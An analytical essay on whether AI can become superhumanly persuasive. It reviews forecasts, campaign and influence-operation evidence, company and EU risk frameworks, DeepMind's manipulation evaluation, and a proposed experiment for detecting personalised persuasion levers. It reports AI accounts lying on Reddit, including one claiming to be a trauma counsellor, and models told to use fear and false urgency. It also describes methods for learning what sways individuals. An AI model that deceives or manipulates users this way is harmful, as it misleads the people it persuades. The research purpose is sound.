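Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that "super persuasive super intelligences" would "one-shot" many people, meaning win them over in a single exchange. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes both posts. Neither Altman nor Musk explained in them how such persuasion would work.

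*Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that an AI system can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one, much as a politician might choose among speechwriters' drafts. A system that encourages patients to exercise could also adjust its messages using what it has learned from all its other patients. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) imagines systems substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. Linch doesn't think they would need "cognitive exploits", inputs that hijack human thinking as a software exploit hijacks a program.

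Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, expects superhuman persuasion from honest argument alone, because the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that benefits both them and the persuader, and then show them true evidence that it does. An AI very good at finding such opportunities could be extremely persuasive without psychological tricks. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a darker possibility, in which an AI targets a person's allies and social media as well as the person.

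These forecasts require different kinds of knowledge.

| Forecast | What the system has to know | Does it need individual levers? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap conversations change many people's opinions | Which arguments work on average | No |
| A system picks the best of many messages for an audience | Which message works best on that audience | No |
| A system finds people who are open to a harmful suggestion | Cues that mark a susceptible type | No, but it needs personal data |
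| A system controls most of what one person hears | Whom that person listens to | No, if the pressure would work on most people |
| A system offers people things that suit them | Each person's aims | Yes, but people may reveal them |
| A system exploits a weakness peculiar to one person | How that person's responses differ from other people's | Yes |

Binder's route is the easiest way to find something that works on Ana in particular, because she may want to help. She has good reason to tell a travel assistant that she misses her mother and can't afford to fly before June, but no reason to tell the puzzle game what makes her overspend, which she may not know herself.

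Musk's forecast is hard to reconcile with individual levers. A system that persuades Ana in one exchange has had no chance to test anything on her, so it would have to use an argument that works on most people or predict her lever from her records alone. The experiments so far make a broadly effective argument the much more plausible explanation.

### Whether experimental results carry over

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters and professional fundraisers. According to Import AI (2026), they conclude that the remaining question is "how, where, and on whose behalf this capability will be exercised". Sceptics doubt that AI persuasion will work in many settings outside experiments.

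Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that conversations with AI can change opinions. In the large *Science* study, they moved people about 10 points on a 100-point scale, 41 to 52 per cent more than a single static message did. But researchers had paid those people to talk to a chatbot, and Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once a campaign has paid to reach people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That is a useful but modest saving for a technology that can produce arguments almost for free.

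Tadepalli looked for real effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans did about 90 per cent of this spending, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign used AI chatbots to text voters, but only 1.7 per cent responded, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT, in which none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread.

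The attention problem can be severe. On the text-message figures, 1,700 of 100,000 voters would respond and 170 to 340 would keep talking for an hour. Even if the chatbot changed the votes of one in ten of those who kept talking, the campaign would gain only 17 to 34 votes. A typical advertising campaign influences 200 or 300 people, about ten times as many.

The election result is much weaker evidence. Nobody randomly assigned AI adverts to races, and a four-point polling error could easily hide an effect of a quarter of a point. The influence operations are also a biased sample, because OpenAI could report only those it had caught.

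The attention argument doesn't apply to a system that people already choose to use. Ana opens the puzzle game herself and might talk to a chatbot every day. Tadepalli explicitly leaves out cases where an AI controls a platform's recommendations.

Approved experiments may also understate what an unscrupulous persuader could do. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) describes a covert study in which Zurich researchers had GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Its accounts did better than about 98 per cent of users. In an OpenAI test, contractors rated the quality of GPT-4o's arguments at only about the 78th percentile. The gap is hard to interpret because the tests measured different things, but the Reddit accounts also told lies that an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve, such as one account's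 claim to be a trauma counsellor.

Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects. In December Linch rated current systems at persuasion as between expert and peak human level in experiments, but between ordinary people and professionals in real settings. Linch also now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research.

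If attention is the main obstacle, personal data may be more useful for getting a reply than for choosing an argument. Suppose a campaign could double its response rate from 1.7 to 3.4 per cent by timing each text to suit the recipient. It would persuade twice as many people, whereas a 10 per cent more persuasive argument would persuade only 10 per cent more. The campaign would also learn faster, because every text produces a result, even if the recipient ignores it.

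### What could relax the limits

Forecasts of individual levers assume that AI systems will learn far more about each person than they can now. Several developments could help.

Ana might exchange 50 messages a day with a chatbot, compared with five prompts a day in the game. If every message gave an independent result, the chatbot could detect an effect of 0.1 in 63 days instead of 628. But messages in a conversation build on one another, so it would be hard to tell which changed her mind. Drift would also limit accuracy. At the rate assumed earlier, ten times as many decisions would reduce the smallest achievable error only from 0.10 to about 0.06.

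Persistent memory would let a chatbot combine results from many conversations, although these would be confounded unless it varied its approach at random.

Better prior knowledge would help from the first day, if a more capable model could work out from Ana's records which appeals suit her.

The easiest way to learn what sways her is to ask. If people's answers had a correlation of 0.3 with the true effects, one answer would be as informative as about 40 randomised decisions, or eight days of experiments in the running example. At a correlation of 0.7, it would be as informative as 77 days of experiments. People may be good at explaining their reasons, such as that a subscription costs too much, but worse at identifying influences they don't notice, as the patients who tested their suspected heart triggers seem to have been.

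AI could also make people's responses differ more. Whether a message uses expert evidence or an emotional appeal might make little difference to most people, but a message about Ana's sister could affect her strongly and mean nothing to anyone else. So the spread of individual effects depends partly on what messages a system can write.

The table gives a quantity that a forecaster could track for each development, including the two that matter for generic persuasion.

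| Development | Quantity to track | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| More interactions | Randomised decisions per user per day, each with its own outcome | Five in HeartSteps |
| Persistent memory | Correlation between a person's estimated effects in two separate periods | No good measurement for persuasion |
| Better prior knowledge | Share of the variation in individual effects that a system can predict before first contact | No good measurement; digital twins explain about 4% of the variation in people's answers |
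| Asking the person | Correlation between the effects people expect and the measured effects | No good measurement for persuasion |
| More personal messages | Spread of individual effects, with its reliability | No good measurement for persuasion |
| Cheaper generic persuasion | Cost per persuaded person, including the cost of reaching people | $48–75 per voter |
| Better access to attention | Share of people contacted who respond | 1.7% in one text campaign |

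Other limits don't depend on technology. A system still couldn't observe both of Ana's potential outcomes, repeat a decision she makes only once, or rely on old results after she has changed.

### How companies and regulators treat the risk

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, originally covered persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that this would include monitoring how people use models after release. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, objected that persuasion was no longer even listed as an area for further research.

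OpenAI included manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework sets out three tiers of capability for cyber offence, for weapons such as biological ones, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release often suits this risk better than testing before release.

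Monitoring is reasonable for influence operations, since nobody can observe how far a campaign spreads until it has begun. It is less useful for measuring influence on individuals. A chat log can show that a model tried to manipulate a user, but not what the user would have believed without the attempt.

Google DeepMind (2025) took the opposite course and added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the threshold is exploratory, and a model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google also sets lower "alert thresholds" to give early warning. It recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of such a model, partly because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society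 could defend itself. A model could reach the threshold through generic persuasion alone, while one that found strong levers for only a few people might not reach it.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists manipulation among four risks that providers must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) quotes the code's definition, which covers attempts to influence large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or "personalised targeting". Neither Google's threshold nor OpenAI's definition mentions personalisation.

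The underlying EU rules took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The code's text, on the same site, asks for rigorous evaluations and lists large enough samples, statistical power and control of confounding as examples of how to show rigour. A provider that searched its chat logs for signs of personal levers would struggle to meet that standard.

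The AI Act bans some manipulative practices if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu mentions systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability. Many people share these vulnerabilities, so a regulator could show the harm with group averages, without proving what happened to any one person.

### DeepMind's evaluation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports the most detailed published test linked to one of these thresholds. It describes nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, personal finance and health.

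Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how strongly they supported a policy or how much of a sum they would put into a risky fund. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions. In two, participants exchanged at least five rounds of messages with a model that had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. In one of these, the model was told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other, it was given the goal without these tactics and told not to deceive. The third group read cards with one-sided arguments.

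Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to see an adviser, and could give up or risk part of a small bonus. Akbulut and colleagues had invented the charities, funds and food supplements involved.

The model did better than the cards at changing opinions about policy and finance. It also made people more likely to sign petitions in the policy studies and to stake their bonus in the finance studies. The health results were mixed, and the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries.

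In the policy studies, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was not. Yet the two versions were about equally effective in those studies and in most of the finance comparisons. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less influence, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. Akbulut and colleagues didn't randomise individual tactics, so the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

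Google DeepMind (2026) connects this research to its manipulation threshold. The design suits that purpose because the threshold concerns how much a model can change beliefs and behaviour in general. But the evaluation couldn't detect an individual lever, because each person had only one session under one condition, and Akbulut and colleagues left highly personalised techniques to future work. The results differed between countries, but these are group differences, and the tasks also varied slightly by country.

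One of the outcome measures would also be unsuitable for studying individuals. It counted participants as "flipped" if their opinion crossed the midpoint of the scale in the intended direction. A move from 51 to 49 could therefore count, but a much larger move from 95 to 55 could not. Labelling headache patients "responders" when their pain stops within two hours has the same problem.

### A test that could detect individual levers

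A better test would give a system time to learn about each participant, make it commit to a plan for that person, and then check the plan in new conversations. It could work like this:

1. Test many generic strategies on a separate group of people, and choose the best.
2. Let the system have 60 short conversations with each participant over a month, on a different topic each time. It can ask questions, and it varies its appeals at random.
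3. Have the system write a plan for each participant and predict how much better than the generic strategy it will work. The researchers store the plans and predictions so that nobody can change them.
4. In the second month, randomly assign each of 60 new conversations to one of three arms. The *best-generic* arm uses the winning strategy, the *true-profile* arm adds the participant's own profile and plan, and the *swapped-profile* arm adds another participant's.
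5. Repeat the fourth step six months later with new topics and the same plans.

The targeting gain is the average result with the true profile minus the average with the best generic strategy. The swapped profile is a control, like the falsely personalised messages in earlier experiments, and should come from someone of the same age group, sex and politics. If Ana's own plan works better on her than a plan made for a woman who matches her on these characteristics, they can't explain the difference.

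All three arms should use the same model, with the same limits on length and time. The system should use profiles only to choose its approach, without mentioning personal details. Otherwise, when given a swapped profile, it might tell Ana about a sister she doesn't have, and it would fail only because she noticed the mistake.

The researchers can also check the predictions by sorting participants into four groups according to predicted gain. The group with the highest predictions should have the largest measured gain. The retest shows whether the gains last.

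### How many people it would take

Let s be the standard deviation of opinion change from one conversation to the next, and θ the spread across people of their true gains from personalisation. With m conversations per arm in each month, the variance of one person's measured gain is

θ² + 2s²/m

The reliability of these measurements is

r = θ² / (θ² + 2s²/m)

If individual gains last, r is also the expected correlation between people's results in the test and the retest. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small correlation at the 5 per cent level, the study needs about

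N ≈ 7.84 / r²

participants. The table sets s to 1.

| True spread of gains, θ | 10 conversations per arm | 20 conversations per arm | 40 conversations per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51,000 people | 13,000 | 3,500 |
| 0.1 | 3,500 | 950 | 280 |
| 0.2 | 280 | 95 | 40 |

If s is 20 points on a 100-point opinion scale, a θ of 0.1 means individual gains typically vary by two points. With 20 conversations per arm in each month, the study would need about 950 people. If a third of participants dropped out, the researchers would need to recruit about 1,400. Each person who finished would have 180 conversations, including those in the learning month. If each conversation took five minutes and participants earned £10 an hour, paying 950 people would cost about £143,000, which a large AI company could afford.

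A study of this size could detect an average targeting gain of about 0.45 points, whereas the earlier experiment with GPT-4 messages could reliably detect only gains of more than three points.

The test might still miss what a system learns from experiments alone. Suppose the system chooses between two appeals that work equally well on average, people's responses to them differ with a spread of 0.1, and the system has only the 60 randomised conversations to learn from. The expected gain is then about 0.3 points, so a null result would not prove that individual levers don't exist. As a separate check, the researchers can use the learning month to test whether people who respond better to one appeal in the first two weeks still do so in the next two.

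The researchers should report the estimated spread of gains and its reliability, as well as the average gain, because a small average could hide a few large effects. Suppose personalisation produces a gain of 10 points for 4 per cent of people and none for the rest. The 5 per cent of participants with the best first results would then gain about 3.3 points on average in the retest. If gains followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, they would gain about 1.6 points. With only 48 people in that group, the study could provide some evidence about which pattern is true, but not enough to be conclusive.

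The researchers would also learn little about Ana. Even with both months combined, the reliability of her measured gain would be about 0.17 if θ is 0.1, so they would place her correctly above or below average only 63 per cent of the time. To confirm a strong lever for her alone, with an effect of 10 points, they would need about 63 conversations in each of the two arms.

### Consent, harmless outcomes and simulated users

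Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment. Under an ethics committee's supervision, they misled participants about some of the organisations and products, then explained the truth afterwards with a video, written information and a compulsory quiz. Withholding the truth from participants would be harder to justify in an eight-month study.

Participants could instead consent in advance to an AI trying to change their opinions, sometimes by using what it knows about them. The researchers would hide only which arm each conversation belonged to. Knowing the AI's aim might make people more guarded, but warnings about personality-matched political adverts didn't remove those adverts' advantage. Participants should be able to leave at any time, and the researchers should delete the plans after the retest, because a plan that works shows how to manipulate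 a real person.

The topics could be harmless, such as which of two invented islands makes the better holiday, or how to divide a few pence between two good charities. But people may give up such opinions more easily than their politics or savings. Linch has a similar doubt about the fundraising result of Hackenburg and colleagues, because the donations were only fractions of a pound. A lever that works on holiday preferences would show that a system can find individual levers, but not that it can use them to take someone's savings. If the system found nothing, people might still have levers that involve fear, loneliness or debt, which no ethical study would test.

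Simulated users would avoid these problems, but they don't behave like people. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations, the model used manipulative tactics more often than it did with real participants, probably because the simulated users responded differently. A more serious problem for studying individual levers is that simulated users differ from one another only in the ways their designer or the underlying model makes them differ. Researchers could test their methods by giving simulated users levers of known strength, then checking whether the system finds them and whether the analysis recovers the correct spread, but only real participants can show how large the spread is in people.
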